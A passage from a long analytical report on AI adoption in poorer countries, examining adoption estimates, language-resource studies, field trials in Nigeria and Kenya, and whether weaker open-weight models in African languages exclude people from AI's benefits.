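| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Difference (points) | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |

Microsoft describes the divide between North and South as widening, and the gap did grow in percentage points. But the share of people using AI grew at almost the same rate in both groups, by 26% in the North and 24% in the South, so the North's share stayed at about 1.8 times the South's.

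Much of the difference comes from internet access, which 90.1% of people have in the North and 65.7% in the South. Among people who are online, about 31% use AI in the North (27.5 ÷ 90.1) and 23% in the South (15.4 ÷ 65.7), so the North-to-South ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.3.

The poorest countries use ChatGPT much less than middle-income ones. Mahler and colleagues report that in May 2025, high-income countries had nearly 50 times as many ChatGPT visits per internet user as low-income countries, 8 times as many as lower-middle-income countries and 3 times as many as upper-middle-income ones. They also cite Anthropic data that put Claude use in poorer countries at about a tenth of the level in high-income ones. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) estimates that low-income countries account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use.

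OpenAI gave a more positive account in September 2025, when it said that ChatGPT was growing over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. Both accounts can be true, because a country where use rises from 1% to 2% has doubled its use but added only one percentage point.

### How Microsoft estimates the number of users

The gap is much smaller in Microsoft's figures than in the ChatGPT visits. Microsoft estimates use at 31.3% in the United States and 7.6% in Ethiopia, a ratio of about 4. Some of the difference arises because Microsoft counts people rather than visits and includes other chatbots, but some may come from the way Microsoft produces its estimates.

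*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates AI use by taking the share of Windows users who visit AI websites and multiplying it by a factor for how many people have a computer or tablet. To add phone users, it assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers in the same way as the rest of their internet use.

Suppose 40% of Windows users in a poor country use AI, the computer factor is 0.1, and people use the internet twice as much on phones as on computers. The estimate is then that 4% of the population uses AI on computers (40% × 0.1) and 8% on phones. If the two groups overlap only by chance, 0.3% of people are in both, so the total is 11.7%. Two thirds of that total comes from the assumption about phones, which can't be checked with Windows data.

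The researchers also set a minimum of 0.1 for the computer factor, because estimates for countries with very few computers would otherwise be unrealistically low. This is reasonable, but it makes the figures for the poorest countries depend partly on an assumed value.

Countries with too little data share a regional average. Twelve West African countries, including Nigeria and Ghana, are all listed at 10.1% for early 2026, and eight East African ones, including Ethiopia and Tanzania, at 7.6%. Altogether, 29 African countries have only four different figures between them. The data therefore can't show whether Nigeria and Ghana differ.

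The method also misses people who use AI without visiting an AI website. It would not count a mother who texts a health line that uses a language model in the background, or a farmer who asks a chatbot questions on WhatsApp.

### Is adoption lower where languages have little text?

In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) used these estimates to test whether language holds back adoption. They sorted languages into high-, mid- and low-resource groups by the amount of web text in FineWeb2. Then they had GPT-5 identify each country's dominant language from the CIA World Factbook, and put the country in that language's group.

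In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people in the low-resource countries used AI, compared with 21.3% in the others. Language can't explain all of that 11.4-point difference, because the low-resource countries are also poorer and have worse internet access. Misra and colleagues therefore adjusted for income per person, electricity, internet access and the age of the population. In effect, they gave more weight to the other countries that most resembled the low-resource ones.

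After the adjustment, the difference was 2.1 percentage points. By this estimate, 12.1% of people in low-resource countries would use AI if their languages had more text, instead of 10.0%. Misra and colleagues describe this as a shortfall of about 20%, which is 2.1 divided by 10.0. The shortfall is 17% if 2.1 is divided by 12.1 instead.

Even if the estimate is right, language accounts for less than a fifth of the original 11.4-point difference. Most of the rest is associated with income, infrastructure and age.

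The evidence for the 2.1 points is also fairly weak. Misra and colleagues estimated the effect in four ways and got 1.7 to 2.3 points, but two of the confidence intervals include zero. After weighting, they had the equivalent of only about 21 comparison countries. The intervals should probably be even wider, because the study seems to count each of the 29 African countries with shared figures as a separate observation among its 147 economies.

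The labels are a bigger problem. This table combines them with Microsoft's figures for some of the larger developing countries:

| Country | Language label | Early 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Mid | 21.2% | 26.5% |
| South Africa | Low | 19.3% | 23.1% |
| Philippines | Low | 17.1% | 20.1% |
| India | Mid | 14.2% | 17.6% |
| Indonesia | Low | 11.7% | 14.1% |
| Senegal | High | 12.4% | 13.9% |
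| Pakistan | Low | 9.7% | 11.4% |
| Nigeria (regional average) | High | 8.7% | 10.1% |
| Ghana (regional average) | Low | 8.7% | 10.1% |
| Kenya | High | 7.8% | 8.7% |
| Bangladesh | Mid | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Ethiopia (regional average) | Low | 6.4% | 7.6% |
| Cambodia | Low | 4.6% | 5.7% |

Nigeria and Kenya count as high-resource because English is an official language. Senegal does because French is, although most people there speak Wolof. Haiti is high-resource too, even though nearly all Haitians speak Haitian Creole. Misra and colleagues give Indonesian as an example of a mid-resource language but label Indonesia low-resource. If Hausa or Wolof speakers avoid AI because it handles their languages badly, the study counts their avoidance as low use in a high-resource country, which makes the effect of language look smaller than it is.

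The shared regional figures also hide any real effect of language within West Africa. Twelve countries there have the same figure, although the study labels five of them low-resource and seven mid- or high-resource.

The study may also overstate the effect because it doesn't adjust for schooling, digital skills, literacy or government policy, all of which could be worse in countries whose languages have little text. Misra and colleagues conclude that language is an independent barrier, but a comparison of countries at one point in time can't establish that. They also found no change between 2024 and 2025 that they could distinguish from chance.

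And the study doesn't separate open-weight from proprietary models, so it says nothing about whether the gap between them affects adoption.

### What happened when models got better at Korean

A better way to look for an effect of language is to follow one country as models improve in its language. South Korea is the best-known case. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored 16 on the country's university entrance exam, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Free users got the better models during 2025. The share of Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% in early 2025 to 37.1% a year later, the largest percentage-point increase of any country.

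But two other things happened that year. The government passed an AI law and promoted AI in schools and public services, and ChatGPT pictures in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli went viral. Microsoft lists all three as causes, and its data can't separate their effects. Japan's adoption also rose quickly, from 16.7% to 22.5%, as models improved in Japanese.

Both countries are rich, with excellent internet access, and both languages have plenty of text. Better AI performance in Hausa might not have the same effect in northern Nigeria, where many people have no smartphone. Growth in Laos and Cambodia is somewhat encouraging. Use there rose by 31% and 25% between early 2025 and early 2026, compared with 18% worldwide, though these increases amount to only 1.8 and 1.1 percentage points.

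### DeepSeek in Africa

Probably only a minority of chatbot users in poorer countries rely on open-weight models, although the exclusion argument depends on many people there doing so. ChatGPT alone received 77% of visits to the 60 most popular generative AI tools in April 2025.

DeepSeek is the main open-weight rival. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek's market share is 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and that its use is two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. Microsoft doesn't give an overall share for Africa. If DeepSeek had 5% of the market in a typical country elsewhere, it would have 10% to 20% in Africa, and most African users would still use proprietary chatbots.

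These estimates deserve some caution. Microsoft has limited data from Russia and, to some extent, China, where DeepSeek is strongest. Microsoft also sells its own chatbot and owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer of a Chinese competitor.

Most Africans who use DeepSeek don't run the model themselves. DeepSeek offers a free chatbot that doesn't require a credit card, and Huawei and other Chinese companies have promoted it through African telecom services. Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's popularity to a combination of openness, price and distribution. Price and distribution probably matter most to ordinary users, who have no use for the weights. A free proprietary chatbot with the same promotion might have done equally well.

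DeepSeek's free chatbot doesn't necessarily give worse answers than a free proprietary one, since DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4.1 in several African languages on translated exam questions. The small models that perform poorly in African languages mainly concern organisations that want to run a model on their own hardware.

Website visits can't show which models those organisations use. If a Kenyan charity builds a service on Llama or GPT, its users don't appear in any of these figures.

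### Which language do people write in?

None of these adoption figures include the language people write in. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because a Kenyan who writes to ChatGPT in English is not affected if the model is bad at Swahili.

Many current users in Africa may well write in English or French. In middle-income countries, IT workers and teachers account for nearly three quarters of AI use at work, according to Mahler and colleagues. People in these jobs have usually been through secondary school, which in much of Africa is taught in English or French. Microsoft's estimates also start from people with Windows computers, who tend to be better off and better educated than their neighbours.

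The language gap may matter more than records of the languages people use suggest. People who speak only Hausa may have tried a chatbot once, found it useless and given up, or never tried one at all. They would then be missing from those records, making demand for Hausa look lower than it is.

Many people also mix languages. The Center for Global Development's *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World’s Languages* gives the example of a Rwandan mother who speaks Kinyarwanda but uses French words when she talks about health. It also notes that the Swahili of inland Congo differs from that of the Kenyan coast. Translated exams don't test mixed languages or regional varieties, so a model's score in standard Swahili may overstate how well it understands real messages.

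### Three trials with GPT-4

Adoption figures don't show whether AI does people any good. For that, researchers need to give it to some people and not to others, then compare the results. Three of the best-known studies of this kind in Africa all used OpenAI's proprietary models:

| Study | Model | Language | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| After-school tutoring, Nigeria | GPT-4, through Microsoft Copilot | English | English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations |
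| Business advice, Kenya | GPT-4, through WhatsApp | Probably mostly English | No average effect on business performance |
| Penda Health clinics, Nairobi | GPT-4o | English medical notes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors |

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank paper by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), reports a trial of after-school English lessons with Copilot in Nigeria's Edo State. The researchers randomly chose secondary-school students for the lessons, which teachers guided and which ran for six weeks. These students' English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with those of students who were not chosen. That is enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile, a large effect for such a short programme. Girls and students who started with better grades gained the most.

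The comparison group did not get extra lessons, so some of the gain could have come from spending more time on English with a teacher, and the trial can't show how much Copilot added. The result is also hard to apply to other languages because the students were learning English. GPT-4's weakness in Nigerian languages would have mattered much less to them than to a student learning mathematics in Hausa.

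*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with 640 Kenyan small-business owners. Some got a GPT-4 mentor on WhatsApp, and the rest got an ordinary business guide. After five months, the mentor had made no difference on average. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved by just over 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse.

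The two groups asked for advice about equally often, but the struggling owners asked about harder problems. Otis and colleagues suggest this is why they did worse. If so, a model with better Swahili would not have helped them much. The owners probably wrote mostly in English, an official language of Kenya and the usual one for business training, so the trial offers little evidence about the effect of language.

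The largest of the three studies took place at Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a tool that read their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. There was no clear difference in how many patients felt better afterwards. OpenAI, which made the model, helped run the study.

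A patient at Penda can describe a fever in Swahili, but the clinician writes the notes in English, so the model only has to process English. Relying on a bilingual worker may be the simplest way around the language gap, though it doesn't help people without access to a nurse, teacher or farm adviser who speaks both languages.

All three studies used models that are now old. The open-weight DeepSeek-V3 tied with GPT-4.1 on English exams, and GPT-4.1 is newer than either model used in the trials. An English-language service like these could therefore probably get similar results today with an open-weight model. This is an inference from exam scores, though, and a field trial could easily turn out differently.

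### What the wider evidence looks like

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* finds that AI tutoring has led to meaningful gains in several countries. But only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure whether it affected patients' health or the quality or efficiency of care, and the report concludes that few uses have strong enough evidence for large-scale deployment.

Some benefits of AI, such as lower data use, depend little on how capable the model is. For teachers in Sierra Leone, a typical web search uses about 2.5 megabytes of mobile data, while an AI answer over WhatsApp uses less than a kilobyte, according to Policy Magazine's *AI and the Global Majority*.

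Mahler and colleagues report that such a package costs over 15% of an average person's total budget in low-income countries. A slightly worse answer sent by text message, which costs almost nothing to receive, may be more useful to a teacher than a web page that is expensive to load. This applies to both open-weight and proprietary models, since a text message is the same size whichever model wrote it.

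### Jacaranda Health and other local services

Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit, runs a messaging service for pregnant women and new mothers. It trained Meta's open-weight Llama model further on Swahili to deal with the language gap, and released the result as UlizaLlama.

Jacaranda also had data that most organisations lack. According to the Center for Global Development, Jacaranda adapted its service with over a million real questions and answers about the health of mothers and babies. These show how Kenyan women write about bleeding or breastfeeding, which web pages and scripture could not.

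But collecting so much data is slow and expensive, and the Center for Global Development notes that organisations usually gather it for their own purposes. Others may not be able to use it, and even when they can, it may not have been checked well enough to train a general model. A charity that wants to offer the same service in Luo or Somali may have to start almost from scratch.

Jacaranda's service shows that a small organisation can build something useful from an open-weight model, but not that using one was the best choice. A newer proprietary model might answer the same Swahili questions better without extra training. To find out, Jacaranda would have to run both models on the same messages and repeat the comparison as each improved.

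The Center for Global Development also argues that broad language coverage, such as the 1,600 languages in Meta's speech system, has not led to reliable services. It mentions many reports of failures, including mistranslated medical and farming advice. It argues that only local people can judge whether a system works in their language and gives correct local information, such as which treatments a nearby clinic has in stock.

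### What else holds adoption back

Even a model with perfect Swahili would not reach most people who don't use AI now. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* reports that 2.2 billion people are offline. According to the World Development Report, many more people in developing countries own a basic mobile phone than a smartphone. Mahler and colleagues note that less than 5% of people in low-income countries used basic digital services such as email and web search in 2023.

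Organisations face other obstacles. In *Closing the Adoption Gap*, published by the US think tank New America in July 2026, Kapur and Rosenberg used interviews, surveys and case studies to examine why AI gets so little use in the Global South compared with what it can do. They argue that the debate about AI pays too much attention to the abilities of the best models and too little to this gap. In their account, governments and charities have to introduce AI with little money, limited state capacity and fragile institutions, so success depends on fitting it into the way people already work.

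Evidence of this kind is good at revealing obstacles that test scores miss, but it can't show how much each one matters. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* similarly lists weak management and institutions as obstacles, along with problems with electricity, connectivity, data and skills. Businesses that don't adopt AI mostly blame a lack of information and money, according to the bank's World Development Report.

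The World Development Report names limited skills, connectivity and support for local languages as the three central barriers to using AI in public services that deal directly with citizens, especially in low- and lower-middle-income countries. This is roughly consistent with the cross-country estimate, which also suggests that language is an obstacle but not the main one. Language may become more important as more people get online, because new users are likely to have less schooling and weaker English than current ones.

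### A direct comparison of the two kinds of model

None of the three trials compared an open-weight model with a proprietary one or tested how well a model works in an African language, so they can't show whether the gap in test scores affects patients or students. A model that scores 15 points lower on Swahili exam questions might give equally good advice about fever, because the questions mothers ask are easier than medical exam questions. Or it might misunderstand one message in ten and lose their trust.

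A health line could find out by randomly assigning each new user to one of the two models and checking later whether she had followed the right advice, such as going to a clinic when she had a danger sign. Suppose 60% of women did so with the proprietary model and 55% with the open-weight one. The usual rule of thumb for a trial with an 80% chance of detecting such a difference is

users per group ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

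where p is the average of the two rates (0.575) and d is the difference between them (0.05). This gives about 1,560 women per group, or a little over 3,100 in total. For a service that answers 100,000 messages a month, finding that many users would be easy, and with the cheaper models, the bill for tokens would be trivial. Following up with the women and having doctors who speak Swahili or Amharic review the answers would cost far more.

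## The argument that the gap excludes people in poorer countries

Without a direct comparison in the field, the claim that the gap shuts people out still depends on argument.

### Who makes the argument

The best-known versions of this argument concern the gap between English and other languages, which Stanford HAI blames on a shortage of good text in most languages. In an interview published by Stanford HAI, Sanmi Koyejo, the white paper's senior author, warns that diagnostic tools that work only in English would add to inequality where health care is already hard to get, and that workers who are fluent in English will get ahead as AI changes their jobs. The article gives Vietnamese, with 97 million speakers, as an example of a language that models handle badly. That is a poor example now, since strong proprietary and open-weight models lost only a few points in Vietnamese and similar languages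 on translated mathematics questions.

Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* that the gap reinforces itself. Developers often train models on text generated by other models, and use models to grade the results. Both methods work best in languages that models already handle well, so they help English more than Yoruba. Speakers of smaller languages also tend to have the least access to the chips they would need to improve models for their languages. The paper comes from Cohere, which sells multilingual models and could benefit if governments followed the paper's advice to fund multilingual research.

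CEPA attributes the gap to market incentives, since companies compete to build a few top models for a few big languages and have little reason to spend money on the rest. Tech Policy Press' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap* adds that people with better models gain an advantage that grows over time. The two articles share several sentences, so they are probably one argument published twice. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) also criticizes AI companies for leaving behind many potential customers outside the Global North.

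These arguments would all apply even if every model were proprietary. The argument about open-weight models appears mostly in technical papers. Monjur and colleagues found that their web agents' performance dropped more outside English with open-weight models than with proprietary ones. They call this a practical problem because open-weight models are the accessible alternative to expensive proprietary ones. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which presents open models for Portuguese, makes almost the opposite complaint, that reliance on closed models limits adoption in places with few resources.

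### The argument step by step

Combining the two kinds of complaint gives an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Open-weight models trail proprietary ones most in the languages of poorer countries.
2. People and organisations in those countries have to rely on open-weight models.
3. They need AI that works in their own language.
4. The shortfall is large enough to take away the benefit.
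5. So the gap excludes them from the benefits of AI.

The argument applies only to people who are limited to open-weight models and also need a model that works in a local language. Suppose 30 of every 100 clinics in a country meet the first condition and 60 meet the second. If the two conditions are unrelated, only 18 clinics meet both (0.3 × 60). The overlap could be as large as 30 if the clinics without an internet connection are also the ones whose patients speak no English, which seems quite likely. In either case, the argument doesn't apply to at least 70 of the clinics, though they may have other problems.

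For the gap to exclude people, the proprietary model also has to be good enough to help them. Otomi speakers in Mexico may well be excluded from the benefits of AI, but not because of the gap, since both kinds of model did badly in indigenous languages of the Americas.

### Are open-weight models furthest behind in these languages?

The gap is about as wide in Indonesian or Vietnamese as in English. It is wider mainly in languages with much less text, such as Swahili, Zulu and Amharic, so a claim about the languages of poorer countries in general is too broad.

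A better objection is that most tests left out the best open-weight models. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, included them. They gave medical questions in 12 languages to 12 proprietary and 44 open-weight models, and ran every test five times. Four of the languages were African: Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. These are some of the average scores over all 12:

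| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash (proprietary) | 77.3 |
| o4-mini (proprietary) | 77.2 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning (proprietary) | 76.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 58.8 |

GPT-OSS-120B was 2.5 points behind Gemini on average across the twelve languages. If the two models tied in the other eight languages, the gap in the four African ones would average 7.5 points (2.5 × 12 ÷ 4). That is much less than in *HealMed*, where every proprietary model led every open-weight one by at least 19 points on average in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The questions in both studies came from the same six collections, but *HealMed* included neither GPT-OSS-120B nor DeepSeek-R1. The choice of open-weight models therefore probably explains much of the difference.

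The comparison somewhat favors open-weight models, because GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting and Gemini-2.5-Flash was not Google's best model. Yang and colleagues also report that Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu were hard for every model. Still, GPT-OSS-120B is far easier to run than DeepSeek-R1, because OpenAI publishes its weights in a compressed form that fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. That hardware is realistic for a university or health ministry, though not for a village clinic.

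CEPA predicts that the gap will grow the longer it exists, and the cycle that Peppin and colleagues describe would also widen it. The evidence on the bigger African languages is more encouraging, since Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen both improved a lot in them from one version to the next.

Languages that developers leave out may not benefit from this progress, since training a model on other African languages did not improve its Ewe or Twi. Open-weight models can therefore improve quickly in Hausa or Swahili and still work poorly for speakers of a language that nobody has collected text for.

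### Do people there have to use open-weight models?

Most individuals in poorer countries don't depend on open-weight models for access to AI. Free proprietary chatbots are already available there, and ChatGPT gets far more visits than any open-weight rival. Proprietary models are also easier to use. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues for open models in research but acknowledges that many companies offer free or cheap closed models, while open-weight ones can require a lot of computing power and expertise.

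Organisations that need a paid interface have little reason to choose open weights on price alone, because the cheapest proprietary models now cost about as much as the cheapest hosted open-weight ones.

*Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) lists poor internet coverage, weak infrastructure and censorship as other reasons why proprietary models such as GPT-4 are less available in lower- and middle-income countries. But people with a bad connection can't use hosted open-weight models either, and are usually left with a small model on their own machine. The argument that the gap excludes people is strongest for this group, because small models did worst in languages such as Amharic.

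The usual reply to the point about free chatbots is that their owners can change the terms. *Finetuning Vision-Language Models as OCR Systems for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of software for reading Manchu, an endangered language of China, lists the risks that a company will discontinue a model, raise its price or block it in certain countries. These risks are real, but a free chatbot still helps people for as long as it is available.

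Open-weight developers can change their minds too. Brookings' *Is Open Access AI the Great Safety Equalizer for African Countries?* points out that developers alone decide what to share and with whom, and says that OpenAI and the French company Mistral retreated from openness. OpenAI has since released the GPT-OSS models, so a retreat can be reversed. Even a developer that retreats can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

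The premise is therefore false for most individual users. It is true for some organisations, such as clinics without a reliable internet connection, charities that are not allowed to send patients' messages to another company, and groups that need to train a model on their own data. It is also true for people in countries that the proprietary companies refuse to serve, if they can get the hardware or find a host that will accept them.

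### Do people need AI in their own language?

Current users in poorer countries are a poor guide to everyone else there, because many of them probably write in English or French, so a model's weak Swahili affects them little. Kumar and Mukherjee (2026), in *AI's English Problem*, put the share of Indians who speak English at about 10%, which leaves well over a billion who don't. They also note that at least 75 African languages have more than a million speakers each. Not all of these people need a model that works in a low-resource language, since hundreds of millions of Indians speak Hindi, which has far more text than Odia or Assamese. But most people in these countries who learn English or French do so at school, and the poorest have usually had the least schooling.

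Alhanai and colleagues call the result a "rich-get-richer" effect. Models help English speakers most, English speakers are already better off, and they then write more of the text that trains the next models.

Translation software could get around the problem by turning a question from Hausa, for example, into English, passing it to a model and translating the answer back. The model would then only have to work in English. Alhanai and colleagues describe this method, which costs very little. Koyejo objects that mistakes carry through from one step to the next and that anything complicated is hard to translate.

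These mistakes can be serious. ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives an example from Malawi. If a pregnant woman says that her water has broken, a model trained on unrepresentative text could translate this as her having "thrown away water". A nurse who read the English version would not know that the woman was in labour.

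Translation would also leave an offline clinic facing the same gap, because the clinic would need an open-weight translator, and proprietary models were clearly ahead at translating the languages of Ghana.

### Is the shortfall large enough to remove the benefit?

A model can be worse than its rival and still be worth using. How good it has to be depends on what a mistake costs. If a right answer is worth *b*, a wrong one does harm *c* and the model is right with probability *a*, then using it helps on average when

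a × b > (1 − a) × c, or a > c ÷ (b + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model has to be right more than half the time to help overall. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, the model has to be right more than 75% of the time.

In Swahili, the leading open-weight models in *HealMed* scored between 59% and 66% on exam questions and paired statements. On these figures, Swahili speakers could benefit from an open-weight model for homework, where the threshold is 50%, but not for choosing a medicine, where it is 75%. In Zulu, none of these models reached 50%, so on the same reasoning Zulu speakers would do better without them for either purpose. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash scored about 80% in Zulu and would pass both thresholds.

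This is only a rough guide, since real questions are often easier than exam questions. Whether a model is worth using also depends on the alternative. A model that is right 60% of the time is a bad substitute for a doctor, but someone who lives two days' walk from the nearest doctor may reasonably accept the risk.

The written answers in *HealMed* show a similar drop. Across ten models, 10.3% of answers scored below 3 out of 5 in English, compared with 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. Eight of the models were open-weight, and the average scores of the two proprietary ones didn't fall. If about 10% of the proprietary models' answers scored below 3 in Zulu, as in English, about 72% of the open-weight models' answers must have done so. The grader, itself a language model, rated 16.6% of the Swahili answers and 22.5% of the Zulu ones as poor on safety, but no doctor checked its scores in either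 language.

Models can also be less safe in languages other than English. *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* (Olofsson, 2026) describes a test in which models, in some cases, refused harmful requests less than half as often in West African languages as in English. This problem affects language models in general, so switching from an open-weight model to a proprietary one would not necessarily fix it.

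The premise holds best for risky uses, small models and languages such as Zulu and Amharic. It is much weaker for everyday questions in Swahili, and it may not hold at all for GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-R1.

### Electricity, connections and skills

Other barriers may keep more people from using AI than language does. According to Digital Watch's *The Foundation of AI Democratizing Compute Data Infrastructure*, Sangbu Kim of the World Bank named five obstacles to wider access: energy, computing power, data, skilled people and sound policy. Of these, only data involves language. Kim said that over 80% of the world's datasets are in high-income countries and less than 2% represent sub-Saharan Africa, and nearly all of those represent South Africa. The cross-country study of adoption attributed less than a fifth of the difference in AI use to language.

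But the order in which countries remove the barriers matters. Imagine a district of 100 people in which 40 are online, and 30 of those 40 read English well. Language keeps 10 people from using an English chatbot, and the lack of a connection keeps out 60. Now suppose everyone gets a connection, but only 5 of the 60 newcomers read English. Language then holds back 65 people instead of 10. Better infrastructure would make the language gap matter more, so its small role in today's difference is a weak reason to put off working on it.

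### Exclusion, worse service and dependence

Advocates often use "exclusion" for three different problems. People are excluded if they can't get a useful answer at all, like an Amharic speaker who can only use a small model on a laptop. They get worse service if the answers are useful but less accurate, slower or more expensive than those an English speaker gets. They are dependent if they get good answers from a foreign company that can change the price or stop serving them. A Zulu speaker who uses Gemini every day is dependent on Google but not excluded.

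Worse service is probably the most common of the three, and the law does little about it. Olofsson notes that the EU's AI Act does not require high-risk systems to work equally well in all the languages of the people they serve, and argues that no major jurisdiction has such a rule. A government could therefore adopt a benefits system that works in English and often fails in Swahili without breaking any AI law. Olofsson wants regulators to treat reliability across languages as a safety requirement.

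Much of the political debate is about dependence. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, objects that a few large companies are in effect renting AI to the rest of the world. Its technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Computer Weekly that closed systems cannot properly reflect the languages and local conditions of different societies. Gemini's results in Swahili and Zulu suggest that he overstates the problem with languages, though he may be right about local conditions.

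Products sold as "sovereign AI" promise governments more control. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) found that most of these products are built on foreign technology, and that they tend to change the form of a government's dependence rather than end it. The paper recommends that governments aim for more choice instead of complete self-sufficiency, for example by using open models.

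A wide gap between open-weight and proprietary models gives proprietary suppliers more power over their customers, even those who never use an open-weight model. The gap matters a lot for this, arguably more than it does for exclusion. If an open-weight model is nearly as good in Hausa, a Nigerian hospital can leave its proprietary supplier whenever the price goes up. But if the open-weight model is 15 points worse, leaving means giving patients worse advice, so the hospital will probably pay the higher price.

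### The language-data coalition led by the Gates Foundation

The largest proposed remedy aims to make models better in neglected languages. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) reports that 60 organisations promised on 21 September 2026 to work towards a shared goal. The goal is for an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are poorly represented in today's models to be able to use AI "in their own language and voice" within five years. The signatories include Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, the World Bank and Masakhane, a network of African language researchers.

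The members plan to build openly licensed language data, develop tests that track progress, turn the data into tools and protect people's privacy and consent. At the launch they had not agreed on the coalition's structure or governance, which they expected to settle over the following year. Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, said a secretariat would track what each signatory had promised. So far the coalition has delivered a pledge, though some members had already started relevant work. ABC News reports that Google is funding Project Vaani, an effort to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across all of India's districts.

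*Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the text of the Gates Foundation's commitment, sets no minimum standard, which makes the goal harder to judge. It says only that AI should work well enough for people to accomplish what matters to them. Many Swahili speakers can already do that under a loose reading, but under a strict one few Fulani speakers will be able to in five years.

More open data should narrow the language gap, but not necessarily the gap between open-weight and proprietary models, because Google and OpenAI can train on the same data. It would help open-weight developers more if proprietary companies already have similar text, but outsiders can't check whether they do. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which make many of the best-known open-weight models, are not signatories, but they could still use the data if the licences allow it.

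Collecting the data will be hard. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes researchers who asked South Africa's public broadcaster for local-language material. The broadcaster replied that they would first need a licence, because models trained on the material could be sold. Peppin and colleagues had other problems with Aya, Cohere's volunteer project. Power cuts ended some video meetings early, and a team of 35 Burmese volunteers stopped contributing when civil war broke out.

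Olofsson objects to measuring inclusion by the amount of data. On this view, a community with no say over how companies collect and use its language is still excluded, however well the models score. The Gates-led commitment does promise consent, local ownership and investment in local research. But local control can't replace accuracy, because a mother with a sick child needs a correct answer whoever owns the data.

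The commitment also acknowledges that electricity, internet connections and cheap devices need attention if everyone is to benefit, but the coalition's four areas of work don't include any of these.

### India's public language models

India's government has gone further than most by paying for models as well as data. Its Bhashini programme began in July 2022 and covers more than 22 Indian languages. Kumar and Mukherjee, both consultants to Bhashini, credit it with over 350 open models and more than 4,500 training datasets. Citizens can donate recordings and text through BhashaDaan. Several government services already use the programme's speech and translation models.

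Bhashini addresses two premises of the argument. It makes open models better in Indian languages and gives public bodies an alternative to foreign chatbots and general-purpose open-weight models. Its speech models could also help people who can't read.

However, the number of models is a poor measure of success, because it doesn't show how many people use them or whether they are more accurate than Gemini in Odia. India's subsidised AI chips are another advantage that a small country would struggle to copy. The programme is still growing, and *India’s AI hackathon seeks to build local, open-source tech* (Bhattacharya, 2026) presents a recent competition for developers as part of a wider plan to treat AI as public infrastructure.

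LatamGPT, an open model for Latin America, is a more modest precedent. Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* finds that its value lies mostly in the wider project, which set up research networks in 15 countries, trained hundreds of specialists and gave several countries their first high-performance computers for AI research. These are real gains, but they are unlikely to make anyone in the region give up ChatGPT.

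### Access Now's case for openness

Access Now, an international digital-rights group, is more concerned with dependence than with test scores. In its *Oral Statement* (2026) to a United Nations meeting on AI in Geneva in July, it argued that developers should share models openly enough for poorer countries to build their own technical skills and stop relying on outside expertise. It said people need "agency" over AI as well as access to it. In *Openness in AI development* (2026), its policy analyst Giandana Gigena later cited specific projects as steps towards long-term independence.

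In the exclusion argument, reliance on open-weight models is a disadvantage, but Access Now sees it as part of the solution. Both can be right, because a country may accept somewhat worse answers today to have more control later. A larger gap makes those answers worse, so people who want independence have a strong reason to want it closed.

Access Now has only made an argument, but other groups have shown what people can do with open models. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions in their 12 languages. Its average accuracy rose from 43.8% to 62.2%, higher than the 58.8% of Gemma-3-27B, which is nearly seven times as large. The training questions came from the same collections as the test, so part of the gain comes from practice with the format.

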